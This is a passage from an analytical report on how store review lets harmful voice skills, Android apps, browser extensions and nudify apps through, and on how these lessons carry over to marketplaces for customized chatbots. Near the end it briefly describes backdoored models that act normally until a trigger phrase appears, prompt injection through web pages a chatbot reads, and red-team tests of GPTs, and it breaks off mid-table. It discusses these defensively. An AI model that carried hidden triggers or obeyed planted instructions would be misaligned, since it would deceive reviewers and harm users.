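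The 11% sounds worse than it is. Amazon forbids skills from asking for a positive rating, and 3,464 skills did so. Another 1,709 were health skills without the required medical disclaimer. Even allowing for overlap, these two groups make up at least three-quarters of the flagged skills. The more serious groups were much smaller:

- 623 skills had missing, incomplete or deceptive privacy policies for data they collected
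- 177 produced toxic language
- 146 health skills collected health data
- 34 children's skills collected personal information

Together these come to less than 2% of the skills tested.

Young and colleagues also submitted two skills that asked for positive ratings, and Amazon immediately rejected one. Yet thousands of skills already in the store made the same request. Amazon may have approved those before it began enforcing the rule, or their developers may have added the request later. Either way, stricter checks on new submissions won't catch existing skills unless the operator reviews them again.

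The program also misses some violations. The team examined 100 random skills by hand and found 11 with violations, and the program could detect nine of them. With so few cases, its true miss rate could be anywhere from a few percent to about half. The team reports that 78% of the violations whose depth it measured appeared within the first three exchanges, which suggests that slightly more patient reviewers would have caught most of them. But the program explored most skills to a depth of only seven exchanges, so it would have undercounted later violations, and few of these developers had any reason to hide a violation such as asking for a five-star rating.

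Other studies also found weak checks but fairly little serious abuse. Lentzsch and colleagues collected 90,194 skills from seven national stores and showed that Amazon didn't verify developers' names, so anyone could publish under a trusted company's name. Threatpost adds that only 36,055 of the skills had a unique invocation name, the phrase a user says to open a skill. An attacker could therefore give a skill the same name as a popular one, though the researchers found no substantial abuse of that kind. But NC State reports that among 1,146 skills that requested sensitive data, 23.3% had a missing, misleading or incomplete privacy policy. In January 2023, Le and colleagues collected 54,587 skills and found 141 that asked for personal information with neither a declared permission nor an apparent need for it.

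### Certification from the developers' side

There was little money in voice apps, and thieves who wanted personal data had better places to find it, which may be one reason for the low level of abuse. *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (Seymour, Abdi and colleagues, 2024) reports on interviews with 30 developers, half of them professionals, and analyzes 27 of the interviews. Almost none of the hobbyists had earned anything. One professional described a developer of Alexa games who was making "dozens of dollars a month" after four or five years.

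The developers, who were trying to follow the rules, described the same inconsistency that the Clemson team had found. One asked reviewers "why have you only just noticed this now?" after they rejected a skill over a feature that, by the developer's account, had already passed about 20 times. Another published the same skill in several countries, and the French and Mexican teams objected to different things. A third had a booking app whose available slots changed constantly, so a reviewer who tried it when everything was taken might conclude that it didn't work. These are individual recollections and can't be used to estimate a false alarm rate, but they suggest that certification annoyed honest developers while letting obvious violations through.

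It also gave developers a reason to avoid review, because approval could take a day or two, or two weeks. Some developers therefore designed their skills so that they could make later changes in the back end, which didn't require new certification. Professionals also used personal contacts at Amazon to speed up approval. None of this was malicious, but the back-end changes moved ordinary updates into the part of the app that reviewers couldn't see, where a harmful change would look much like any other.

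Several professionals believed that Amazon checked popular skills more strictly. If they were right, the Clemson results would overstate the danger to the average user, because the team submitted new skills that almost nobody used. Seymour and colleagues raise this possibility. But the professionals were guessing about Amazon's internal procedures, and a skill can become popular after passing an easy first review.

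### What carries over to configured chatbots

Neither platform still works as it did in 2020, so the 100% and 39% figures shouldn't serve as estimates of how often any platform's review fails today. According to Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview*, the company ended the voice apps in question on 13 June 2023 and planned to remove the directory that listed them. Amazon has rebuilt Alexa around generative AI. Yoshitake (2025), in *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+*, announced new developer kits for connecting outside services to it. Developers can now also connect through MCP, the standard that OpenAI's plugins use. Amazon's *Alexa+ Add-on Certification Guidelines* require an add-on to have a clear purpose for any data it asks customers to share, which is close to the unwritten rule that Le and colleagues had inferred.

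The reasons for the failures are more useful than the rates. Configured chatbots also converse and branch, and many depend on an outside server that the developer can change at will. A reviewer who tries three prompts, trusts the developer's description and never comes back will miss much the same things that Amazon's reviewers missed. (Researchers have since found rule-breaking custom GPTs in OpenAI's store.)

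Chatbots are easier to review in one respect. The platform holds a configured chatbot's instructions and files and can read them, whereas Amazon's reviewers didn't have the skill's code. A simple text scan might have found the hate speech in "Surprising Art facts" if it had been part of a custom GPT's instructions. Software can also hold thousands of test conversations with a chatbot, so reviewers now have little reason to stop after three replies.

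In another respect, customized models are harder to vet than voice apps. Most voice apps in these studies had a limited set of replies. On 100 of the more complex skills, SkillDetective reached about 92% of the points in the conversation that the researchers had mapped by hand. A language model composes a new reply each time, so nobody can map its conversations this way or calculate what share of them a test has covered.

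Amazon's new procedure includes more systematic testing before submission. Amazon provides a tool that generates test cases from the developer's description of the service, and developers can add their own before submitting the add-on for certification. These tests are good for checking whether an add-on does what its developer promised. They are less likely to reveal something the developer left out of the description, and each of the 234 Clemson skills contained a violation that its developer could have left out.

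## Independent counts of harmful apps and extensions in official stores

The Clemson experiment measured how often a check fails. The harm that reaches the public also depends on how many bad items developers submit, how many people install them and how long they stay available. Researchers outside the companies have estimated some of these figures for Android apps, Chrome extensions and, in 2026, apps that make fake nude images. Their headline rates range from 0.6% to 70%, largely because they counted different things.

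### Where unwanted Android apps come from

Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, analyzed records collected between June and September 2019 by a security company's antivirus app on 12 million Android devices. The records listed the apps on each device and usually the program that installed each one, so the researchers could distinguish Google Play apps from those installed through a rival store or a web browser. They counted an app as unwanted if at least four engines flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus engines. This definition covers malware and nuisances such as apps with abusive advertising.

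The table shows the five largest sources they identified. The last column compares each source's share of unwanted installs with its share of all installs.

| Source | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of distinct files that were unwanted | Risk per install (Google Play = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% | 1 |
| Alternative app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% | 2.4 |
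| Restored backups | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
| Mostly manual installs | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% | about 19 |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% | about 19 |

Google Play had the lowest risk of the five but still delivered two-thirds of the unwanted installs, because nearly nine in ten installs came from it. If 1% of all installs were unwanted, then out of 100,000 installs, Google Play would account for 87,200, of which 675 (0.8%) would be unwanted. Alternative stores would account for 5,700, of which 104 (1.8%) would be unwanted. The lower rate makes Google Play the safer choice for someone installing an app, but the counts matter more for protecting as many people as possible. Halving Google Play's rate would prevent more than three times as many unwanted installs as eliminating them from every alternative store.

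Kotzias and colleagues describe alternative stores as five times riskier than Google Play, a ratio that counts each distinct file once, however many people installed it. Per install, alternative stores were 2.4 times as risky. Software from phone makers and carriers had twice Google Play's rate of unwanted files when counted by file, but about 19 times its rate when counted by install, which suggests that a few unwanted files went onto a great many phones. Rates also varied widely among alternative stores, from 0.7% of files at Amazon's store to 11.7% at Huawei's.

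The results also depend on how many antivirus engines must flag an app for it to count as unwanted. Across all sources, 18.3% of devices had at least one unwanted app during the four months. That figure would have been 24.3% if two engines had been enough, and 10.0% if 14 had been required. Kotzias and colleagues had VirusTotal results for only 13% of the files and treated the rest as harmless, so they regard their estimate as a lower bound. But some of the flagged files may have been harmless, because the second most common family on these devices was a tool for disguising an app's code, which honest developers also use. The data are also seven years old and come only from people who had antivirus software, so they are a poor guide to how many phones have unwanted apps today.

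### How long harmful Chrome extensions stay up

A browser extension adds a feature such as an ad blocker to a web browser, and many extensions can read the pages a user visits. Google reviews them before publishing them in its Chrome Web Store. Hsu, Tran and Fass (2024), in *What is in the Chrome Web Store?*, used a third-party archive to study extensions that appeared in the store between July 2020 and May 2023. They found 10,426 that Google had removed as malware and 15,404 that it had removed for breaking other policies, and they added 184 with known security flaws. They relied on Google's verdicts to identify malware, so they could not count malware that Google had not detected.

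The malicious extensions had stayed in the store for an average of 380 days after their last update. Hsu and colleagues call this a lower bound, because an extension may already have been malicious before that update. The figure could also be too high in some cases, since older extensions could download new code from a server and turn malicious without an update. One extension, TeleApp, had gone eight and a half years without an update when Google flagged it as malware. Its malicious code may have been there all along or arrived much later.

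Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, crawled the Chrome Web Store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions, along with Google's stated reasons for removals. Malware stayed in the store for a median of 282 days after the offending version was released. Only 13% of the extensions Google removed for any violation had lasted less than a month.

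Extensions removed for non-minor policy violations lasted even longer, a median of 743 days, but some of them may have broken no rule when they first appeared. In June 2021 Google banned developers from publishing many extensions that do much the same thing, and gave wallpaper extensions as an example. Moreno and colleagues found about 44,000 extensions in the largest groups of rule-breakers, and 83% of these replace the new-tab page, usually with a themed wallpaper. A wallpaper extension published in 2019 and removed under the new rule in late 2021 would count as having survived for two years, though it had broken that rule for only a few months.

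Knowing how long malicious extensions stay in the store makes it possible to estimate how many are there at once, which Apple's figures don't allow. The 10,426 malicious extensions that Hsu and colleagues counted come to about 3,700 a year. If each lasted 380 days, the store contained about 3,800 of them at any time, or roughly 3% of its extensions. Moreno and colleagues found only 5,647 extensions labelled as malware in four years, which would lower the estimate to about 1%. Both teams relied on Google's verdicts, so it isn't clear why their counts differ so much. Both estimates assume that malicious extensions entered and left the store at a steady rate, although Google sometimes removed hundreds of extensions within days. They also leave out malware that Google never found.

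A few extensions account for most of the exposure. Hsu and colleagues added up the users each extension had when Google removed it (or at the end of the study) and got 280 million for malware and 346 million for all the extensions they flagged. These totals count someone with three of the extensions three times, but they leave out anyone who had already uninstalled an extension, because the store counts only browsers active in the previous week.

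In Moreno and colleagues' data, half of the removed extensions had no more than about a dozen users. But one group of about 1,200 similar new-tab extensions gathered 154 million users, the most of any group in the study, even though Google removed them unusually fast and none lasted more than about two months.

### Extensions that resemble removed ones

Both teams also compared extensions still in the store with those Google had removed, to look for harmful ones it might have missed. Hsu and colleagues compared the code of 108,859 extensions and found 5,552 that had no known problem but shared a nearly identical script with a flagged extension. Google removed three of nine screenshot tools that shared the same script in January, February and March 2023, although none of the three had changed in that time. The researchers concluded that Google was not using code similarity in its reviews.

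A shared script does not prove harm. Hsu and colleagues describe an extension that had the same code as a malicious one but lacked the permissions needed to run the malicious part. The largest group they found, with 1,397 extensions, shared a snippet that the developers had probably copied from a tutorial.

Moreno and colleagues instead compared behaviour, using a program that groups extensions that declare similar settings and call similar browser functions. The groups from which Google had removed at least one extension contained 100,957 extensions in total. Google had taken down 72% of these, and developers had withdrawn 11%. The other 17,021 (17%) were still available.

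The researchers estimate on this basis that Google fails to detect 17% of the extensions that resemble removed ones. This is not a true miss rate, because a single removal puts a whole group under suspicion. In one group, 717 of 878 members were still in the store. These were simple apps for public kiosks that open a web page, built with Google's own tool. The grouping is also imperfect. In a test on 220 pairs of extensions, the program correctly judged whether the two were similar 83% of the time.

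Their finding about repeats is more useful to an operator. By their count, 86% of the extensions in these groups were near-copies published later than the earliest one that Google took down. Comparing each new submission with past removals would have given reviewers a reason to examine most of these extensions more closely. About 11% of the suspicious extensions still available came from publishers with several previous takedowns.

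Moreno and colleagues looked up the 5,647 Chrome Web Store extensions that Google had labelled as malware in VirusTotal, an outside malware detection service, and found that its engines had flagged only 83, or 1%. VirusTotal had no record of 95% of the extensions, and the engines flagged 31% of the 270 it did have. A researcher who counted unknown files as harmless, as Kotzias and colleagues did for Android, would have concluded that the store had almost no malware.

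Google's labels are also imperfect. Moreno and colleagues inspected 90 widely used extensions that Google had labelled as malware and VirusTotal had no record of, and found no clear reason for the label for 29 of them.

### "Nudify" apps in both mobile stores

Researchers who study malware can rely on verdicts from Google or antivirus engines, but to find apps that break a content rule, they often have to test the apps themselves. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, did this three times in 2026 with "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos. Apple and Google both prohibit such apps. Its testers uploaded AI-generated pictures of clothed women and asked each app to undress them, or to put a clothed woman's face on a nude body.

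In January, the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* identified 55 nudify apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's store. Of these, 38 were in both stores, leaving 64 different apps with 705 million combined downloads. The testers found them through searches and a list from CNBC. The group says only that it tested dozens of apps, so its figures don't show what share of the tested apps were nudify apps.

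For its April investigation, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, Tech Transparency Project tested the top ten results for seven search terms, including "undress" and "face swap". In Apple's store, 18 of 46 apps (39%) could digitally undress women, as could 20 of 49 (41%) on Google Play. These percentages describe what someone searching for such an app would find, not the share of such apps in either store.

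Some apps in the tally are open to dispute because they would only put a woman in a bikini or other scanty clothing. Two apps that had produced nudity in January produced only bikini pictures by April, but the group still considered them violations of Google's rule against degrading or objectifying people. The maker of Kindroid, a companion app that would not produce a topless picture but did produce one in a bikini, replied that swimwear isn't sexual content. Another developer said Google had investigated its app after the January report and found it complied with every policy.

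Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026) reports that four test accounts set up in October for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two of them with parental controls, had access to 135 nudify apps with 5.5 billion downloads. The apps in the group's April investigation had 483 million. The October search was broader, so these totals don't show that the problem grew elevenfold in six months. The testers had doubled the number of search terms and tried the first 15 results for each, and the new terms included "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which probably brought in popular general-purpose apps. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) notes that the October tally also included apps that could add bikinis or lingerie. The download figures also include people who used the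 apps for ordinary photo editing.

A working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown has a clearer denominator. They tested 155 face-swapping apps by hand, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used to make deepfake nudes*. Of these, 109 (70%) could produce nude images of people without their consent, and another 16 refused some attempts but not all. Including those 16 raises the share to 81%. This rate covers only one type of app, but it suggests that store review did little to keep this capability out.

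Tests like these can also miss apps. The Tech Transparency Project's January and April testers used only free features. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of over 400 apps and websites that pose as innocent tools and reveal a deepfake feature only after installation.

Apple and Google mostly acted on the lists they received. After the January report, Apple said it had removed 28 apps, and Google removed 31. In April, Apple removed 15 and Google seven. In July, San Francisco sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*), and Apple removed several apps afterward (Pal, 2026, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*). The companies may have removed others without publicity, but outsiders kept finding more with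 a few searches.

In October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and tightened its rule against hidden features. Google suspended apps and restricted related searches. Apps that the companies had removed still worked on the test phones.

Apple blames developers who add such features after review. That fits the apps with hidden tools, but other developers apparently did not know what their apps could do. One, who had built an app on xAI's AI model Grok, told the investigators that "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content". A reviewer who relied on that developer's description would not have learned about the problem.

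### Counting harm in a model marketplace

Of these precedents, nudify apps most resemble customized models, because their output depends on the user's request and the underlying model's safeguards. A marketplace that publishes a rate of harmful models should therefore report which requests its testers tried, how many times they tried each one, and whether one harmful answer was enough to fail a model.

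A count of harmful models should come with a measure of exposure, because the count alone gives the same weight to a model that nobody uses and one with a million users. A simple measure is user-days, the number of daily users multiplied by the days the model was available. Suppose a marketplace removes 500 harmful models that each had ten daily users for a year, and one that had 500,000 daily users for a week. The 500 models add up to about 1.8 million user-days, and the single model to 3.5 million. For hosted models, a provider could also estimate the number of harmful conversations. Unlike download figures, this estimate would distinguish a model that people use mainly for abuse from a popular one that a few people misuse.

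To measure survival time, an operator would need to record when each harmful model was approved and removed, and when the rule it broke came into force. The operator would also need to include harmful models that are still online, as Moreno and colleagues did with suspicious extensions. In a marketplace that is only six months old, every removed model lasted less than six months, so averaging only removed models would make even a slow operator seem to remove models quickly.

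## Incident reports: how harmful apps passed review

Store-wide counts can give an estimate of how many harmful apps pass review, but incident reports are the best sources on how they pass. In these reports, a security company analyzes a group of harmful apps and describes what it found. Outsiders can then compare what the store's reviewers could see with what the apps later did.

The documented cases fall into five broad patterns, and a single app can fit several of them. Some apps misbehave only in particular circumstances. Some are harmless at first and turn harmful in a later update. Some contain a harmful component disguised as something ordinary. Some have no malicious code, but their developers lie about what the apps do. Others are copies of apps that the store has already removed, or come from developers it has already banned.

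### Apps that misbehaved only for some users

HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (2025) describes SlopAds, a group of 224 Android apps with more than 38 million downloads from Google Play. The apps opened web pages in windows hidden from the phone's owner, then loaded and clicked the ads on them. This mainly harmed advertisers, who paid for views and clicks that no person had made. HUMAN Security sells protection against advertising fraud.

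Each app first checked how the user had reached its store page. If the user had found it by browsing Google Play, the app matched its description and committed no fraud. If the user had clicked one of the operators' advertisements, the app downloaded the fraud code from the operators' server. It also committed no fraud when it detected signs that someone was analysing it.

Google's reviewers probably saw only the harmless version of the app, because they got it through the submission system and not by clicking an advertisement. Repeating the same test wouldn't have helped. The reviewers did have the code that checked where a user came from, but the operators had disguised it. Such checks are also normal, since honest developers want to know which of their ads work.

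HUMAN Security discovered the scheme through odd patterns in the advertising traffic it monitors for customers. At the peak, the apps accounted for 2.3 billion ad requests a day. The researchers followed the traffic to websites promoting the apps and eventually connected more than 300 of these sites. This method suits fraud that leaves traces in ad traffic, but an app that used the same condition to decide when to steal contact lists would have left no such traces.

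Google removed the apps, and Play Protect, Android's built-in scanner, warned people who still had them and prompted them to uninstall. The operators kept trying to add new apps while HUMAN Security was writing its report. The report gives no upload dates, so it isn't clear how long the apps had been available. It also doesn't give the number of the 38 million downloads that followed a click on an ad, and only those could have led to fraud.

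### Extensions that turned harmful after years of good behaviour

The security company Koi investigated a group of browser extensions whose operator it calls ShadyPanda. Malpedia, a malware catalogue, dates Koi's report to 1 December 2025. Five of the extensions clearly changed after approval. Their publisher uploaded three of them in 2018 and 2019, including Clean Master, which gained over 200,000 installs. According to Koi, all five operated legitimately for years, and some earned Google's "Featured" and "Verified" badges.

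In mid-2024, when the five extensions had more than 300,000 installs in total, the publisher released a harmful update, which browsers installed automatically. The extensions then recorded every site the user visited and contacted a server each hour for new code to run. If the harmful code did not yet exist in 2019, even a careful reviewer of Clean Master that year couldn't have caught it.

The harmful version circulated for more than a year before Koi published its report. The stores had removed the five extensions shortly before publication, but Koi warns that the code remained on browsers that already had it.

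This case accounts for only about 7% of Koi's headline figure of 4.3 million infected users. The other 4 million installs belong to five extensions for Microsoft's Edge browser, which one of the same publishers launched around 2023. Koi describes two of those five as comprehensive spyware but doesn't claim that they operated legitimately for a long period first, so only the 7% supports the account of developers who behave well for a long time before turning on their users. The Edge extensions were still available when Koi published. Microsoft later said it had removed all the extensions identified as malicious, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*.

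Koi goes too far in concluding that stores examine extensions at submission but don't monitor them afterwards. Koi itself reports that the group's extensions from early 2024 were disappearing from the stores within weeks or months, after people reported them. Red Hot Cyber's *ShadyPanda Malware Infects 4.3M Browsers with Chrome Edge Extensions* also points out that, according to Google's documentation, updates go through review. If Google did review the 2024 update, its reviewers approved the harmful version, and the store would need to improve its checks on updates rather than introduce them.

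The badges probably made things worse, because users took them as a sign of safety and the badges stayed in place while the publisher prepared the update. A long clean record is some evidence of honesty, but it also makes an extension more valuable to someone who intends to misuse it. Apple's removals of bait-and-switch apps show that mobile stores also have to deal with apps that change after approval.

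### Harmful code disguised as something ordinary

In *Operation NoVoice*, Zahid, a researcher at the security company McAfee, describes more than 50 Google Play apps that McAfee found and reported to Google. The apps had at least 2.3 million downloads and included phone cleaners, games and photo galleries. They worked as advertised and requested no unusual permissions.

NoVoice's first harmful component was hidden in an image file that displayed normally. The code that unpacked it had a name resembling that of Facebook's developer kit, which many legitimate apps include. Google's reviewers therefore received part of the malware, unlike the fraud code in SlopAds, which arrived only after installation. The rest of NoVoice also came later from a server, and only if the app detected no analyst's test equipment. TechRepublic's *Android Alert* (2026) attributes the apps' success in review to this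 delay, but disguising the first component must have helped too.

Once active, NoVoice used old flaws in Android to take full control of the phone and insert the attackers' code into every app. The researchers recovered one task the attackers gave it, which was to copy the data needed to clone the owner's WhatsApp session. Android's permissions offered no protection because the malware attacked the operating system that enforces them.

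NoVoice probably took over well under 2.3 million phones. The attacks that McAfee recovered used flaws that Android had fixed between 2016 and 2021, so they did not work on phones with security updates from May 2021 or later. Infection rates were highest in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Algeria, India and Kenya, where older and cheaper phones are common. A reviewer with a new phone would have had little chance of seeing the attack succeed.

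Google removed the apps after McAfee's report and banned the developers' accounts. A spokesperson told Tom's Guide (*This dangerous Android malware could be undeletable on older phones*) that Play Protect automatically removes installed copies, which is a stronger response than the warning Google gave SlopAds users. In another campaign, involving 331 apps, Play Protect alerted users and disabled the apps, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya. But removing a NoVoice app presumably doesn't repair a phone it has already taken over. Zahid reports that the malware changes system files and reinstalls missing parts of itself, and that on Android 7 and older it survives even a factory reset. As with SlopAds, McAfee doesn't say when the apps first appeared.

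Reviewers at browser stores have missed similar disguises. ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* (2026) summarizes an investigation by Koi and another company, LayerX, into extensions that hid code in their logos and other images. The extensions were in the Chrome, Firefox and Edge stores, and some had been active since 2020, about five years.

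In this pattern, the store already holds the files with the hidden component, so once its staff learn of a disguise, they can search every existing item for it. Such a search would not have found the fraud code that SlopAds apps downloaded later.

### False promises without malware

An app can also do a great deal of harm without containing anything a malware scanner would detect. WeLiveSecurity, the research site of the security company ESET, describes 28 Google Play apps that claimed to provide the call history of any phone number, and in some cases text messages and WhatsApp call logs too. People downloaded them more than 7.3 million times. Users had to pay to see the results, which the apps made up by combining random phone numbers with names and call times stored in their code.

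The apps asked for no sensitive permissions and had no code that could retrieve real call records, so a reviewer looking for data theft would have found none. But the store description alone should have led a reviewer to object. ESET calls the promised service technically impossible, and if it had been possible, the apps would have been selling strangers' private records. One developer also used the name "Indian gov.in", though the app had no connection with the Indian government.

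ESET found the apps through a Reddit post in November 2025 and reported all 28 to Google on 16 December. Google had removed them by the time ESET (2026) announced its findings on 7 May. ESET doesn't give upload dates, but it lists servers first seen in April and May 2025, so the scheme had probably been running for at least seven months when ESET reported it.

Google could have found the apps without ESET. Many users had left reviews saying that they paid and received nothing, though there were also a few glowing reviews that ESET considers fake. Three of the apps accounted for at least 5 million downloads, so checking only the most popular ones would have covered most of the downloads. Nearly all 28 apps had variations of the same name, so searching for one would have led to the others.

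When Google removed the apps, it also cancelled subscriptions that users had bought through its own billing system. It couldn't refund people who had paid through outside payment apps or typed their card details into a form. Both methods broke Google's payment rules, and those victims had to seek refunds from their payment provider or the scammer. ESET doesn't report how many people paid. Prices went as high as $80, and the cheapest option cost €5 on average.

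### Coming back after a removal

Removing an app doesn't stop its developer from submitting another. In 2017, Google took down a family of malicious apps after researchers at the security company Check Point reported them. Another version then got into the store and reached 5,000 devices before Google removed it four days later, according to Fortune (2017). The low number of devices shows the value of fast removal, but the case also shows that review can miss a new version of known malware.

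Developers can also submit so many apps that losing some hardly matters. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) links more than 1,900 apps to a single campaign that affected over 500,000 devices. That averages about 260 devices per app, so a store that reserves its closest checks for popular apps could miss all of them.

Multiple accounts make it harder to connect such apps. Gadget Hacks reports allegations that networks of developers ran more than 280 apps through dozens of fake accounts. The main source is Stefan Hurzlmeier, the developer of a competing app, who had noticed coordinated ads aimed at his users. He may well be right, but he has a commercial interest in the matter.

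According to the same allegations, one developer renamed an AI chatbot app as a screen-casting app to keep its position in search results. An established listing is valuable because it already has downloads, reviews and a search ranking. In October 2026, a fake version of Google's Chrome browser appeared on Google Play with more than 100,000 downloads. *A fake Chrome app with 100,000+ downloads was spotted* (Cubbins, 2026) reports that the app used a bait-and-switch and paid ads to reach the top of the search results. If the listing had previously offered something else, some of those downloads were of the earlier app. Cubbins updated the article later that day to say the app was gone, and *Google Play Removes Chrome Impersonator With 100K+ Downloads* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also reports the removal.

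One of the fake call-history apps had an internal identifier that described a PDF reader and scanner. Android apps keep the same identifier for as long as they are in the store, so the developer may have converted an old app, or may just have reused some code.

A bad actor can buy a product that users and reviewers already trust. The developer of The Great Suspender, a Chrome extension with about two million users, sold it in 2020, and Google removed it as malware in February 2021. Checks on the original developer's identity did not help once the sale had put someone else in control.

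In a scheme called Konfety, the operators kept harmless apps on Google Play and distributed harmful counterparts elsewhere. HUMAN Security, which calls the Google Play versions decoy twins, found no fraud when it ran them. Google's reviewers were right about the apps they had, but their approval gave the harmful versions a respectable identity to imitate.

### Which cases become public

Companies that sell security products disclosed SlopAds, ShadyPanda, NoVoice and the call-history apps. These companies have a reason to publicize large numbers and new tricks, and Koi ends its report by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. The technical findings deserve more trust than the sales pitch, because the companies also published lists of the apps or files involved, which other researchers can check.

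Outsiders found most of these cases, but that doesn't mean they find most harmful apps. When Google catches an app itself, it has little reason to publish a detailed account, so those cases seldom become incident reports. The reports also leave out apps that tried the same tricks and failed, so they can't be used to calculate how often each trick works. The most successful harmful apps are missing too, because nobody has caught them.

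The number of cases of each type may not reflect how common that type is, because it also depends on what the reporting companies look for. HUMAN Security watches ad traffic and finds ad fraud, while Koi studies extensions and finds malicious updates. A type that no company makes money from detecting may be common and still produce few reports.

The totals also depend on how researchers group the apps. Within a month of its report on 4.3 million browsers, Koi published another that put the number infected by the actor behind ShadyPanda at 8.8 million. Koi links the campaigns through shared servers and similar code, which is reasonable evidence, but unrelated developers could also buy code from the same supplier. News coverage can add to the confusion. Fox News described a set of 145 extensions as having turned harmful after five quiet years, but Koi places those 145 in a crude fraud campaign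 in 2023 and says it was the other five that turned harmful after a long wait.

### The same patterns in customized models

Each way that harmful apps got past reviewers has a counterpart in customized models. The table labels a counterpart "observed" if someone has documented it, and "inferred" if it follows from the app store cases and from how the platforms work.

| What review failed to see | Store example | Counterpart in customized models | Observed or inferred |
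|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional behaviour | SlopAds | Harmful behaviour tied to a rare input | Observed in experiments; inferred for models in public stores |
| Post-approval change | ShadyPanda | Instructions or files edited after approval to cause harm | Inferred |
| Hidden component | NoVoice | Behaviour driven by outside content, such as a web page | Observed as an attack on chatbots; inferred as a builder's way past review |
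| Deceptive promise | Fake call-history apps | A misleading description | Observed in apps built on AI models |
| Repeat entry | Mass-produced adware | Re-uploading a removed model | Observed for downloadable models |

Researchers have trained models that behave normally until the prompt contains a chosen phrase. Such a model is harder to examine than a SlopAds app because an analyst can't find the condition by reading the model's weights. As an easy precaution based on the SlopAds case, reviewers could start some tests from the developer's own advertisements and suggested prompts, as many real users will. That would catch a condition tied to how users reach the model, but not one that depends on a secret phrase.

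Edits after approval should be easier to control for configured chatbots than for browser extensions, because the platform can compare each new version of the instructions and files with the approved one. Deciding which edits need a full review is harder. ShadyPanda is a reason not to exempt builders with long clean records from review, and The Great Suspender is a reason to review a chatbot again when its owner changes.

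The outside content a chatbot reads is a looser match for an app's hidden component. NoVoice carried disguised code, whereas a chatbot that reads web pages can encounter ordinary sentences telling it to do something its user didn't ask for. Researchers have repeatedly shown that chatbots sometimes obey. A dishonest builder could therefore put harmful instructions on a page the chatbot consults instead of in the submission. This tactic is inferred, not documented, although researchers have found malicious agent skills in public marketplaces. A reviewer who reads only the submitted instructions would miss the harmful ones, so the review also has to cover what the chatbot reads and what it can do in response.

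Misleading descriptions are already a problem in apps built on AI models, as shown by the "nudify" apps that posed as innocent photo tools. The call-history case shows that reviewers can also test, without special equipment, whether a product has the access it needs to do what it promises. A chatbot advertised as checking a user's bank account for fraud would fail this test if it had no connection to any bank, and reviewers could establish that without typing a prompt.

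Re-uploading is easiest with downloadable models, since anyone with a copy can publish it again. Users have done this with models that generate images of real people, moving them to Hugging Face after another site banned them. A repository can recognize an exact copy by comparing file fingerprints, but even slight further training changes the fingerprint and may leave the harmful behaviour intact. Operators should therefore keep the prompts that revealed that behaviour in each removed model and try them on new submissions.

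## Studies of public marketplaces for customized chatbots and models

OpenAI can read a GPT's instructions and files when it reviews the GPT for its GPT Store. Outside researchers don't have this access, so they have to judge a GPT by its public listing or by chatting with it, and their findings depend largely on which method they use.

### Talking to 782 GPTs

Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Chatbots*, tested GPTs by talking to them. They searched the store for 15 keywords linked to OpenAI's rules against romantic-companion GPTs, academic dishonesty and violating other people's privacy. The keywords included "girlfriend", "homework" and "hacking". After they dropped GPTs that had no description or didn't run properly, 782 remained.

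OpenAI's model GPT-4o used each GPT's title and description to write five direct requests that might lead the GPT to break the relevant rule. One example is a request for instructions on creating a tool that monitors someone's online activity without their consent. GPT-4o also judged the answers, using a longer version of the rules that the researchers had written because OpenAI's own wording leaves borderline cases open. A GPT failed if any of its answers broke the rule.

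By this standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many GPTs of each kind the keywords found, and it is weak evidence about the rest of the store.

The AI judge agreed closely with human labels, with an F1 score of 0.975 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of flagged answers that were real violations with the share of real violations that the judge flagged.) But the test used only 40 answers, all labelled by one person. Getting 39 of 40 right is compatible with a true accuracy between about 87% and almost 100%.

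Small errors also add up over five answers. If the judge wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers, about 12% of faultless GPTs would fail. The judge must have done better than that on cybersecurity, where only 7.4% of GPTs failed for any reason. It may have done worse on homework and romance, where acceptable answers are harder to tell from violations. The researchers left out requests disguised as stories or role-play because human annotators barely agreed on how to label the answers.

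The wording of a request also affected whether a GPT would help. One cybersecurity GPT gave technical guidance on monitoring tools, refused when the request mentioned that the target hadn't consented, and helped again when the request didn't mention consent.

The results on academic cheating are the hardest to interpret. One widely used GPT, advertised as a tool for searching and summarizing documents, wrote a complete university essay when asked. This breaks the researchers' version of the rule, but most general chatbots would do the same, and the person who hands in the essay is responsible for the cheating.

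Rodriguez and colleagues put the same requests to the base models to find out how much the builders had contributed. They were able to do this for 688 of the GPTs. The table shows the results for GPT-4, and the GPT-4o results were almost identical.

| | GPT-4 broke the rule | GPT-4 followed the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT broke the rule | 348 | 34 | 382 |
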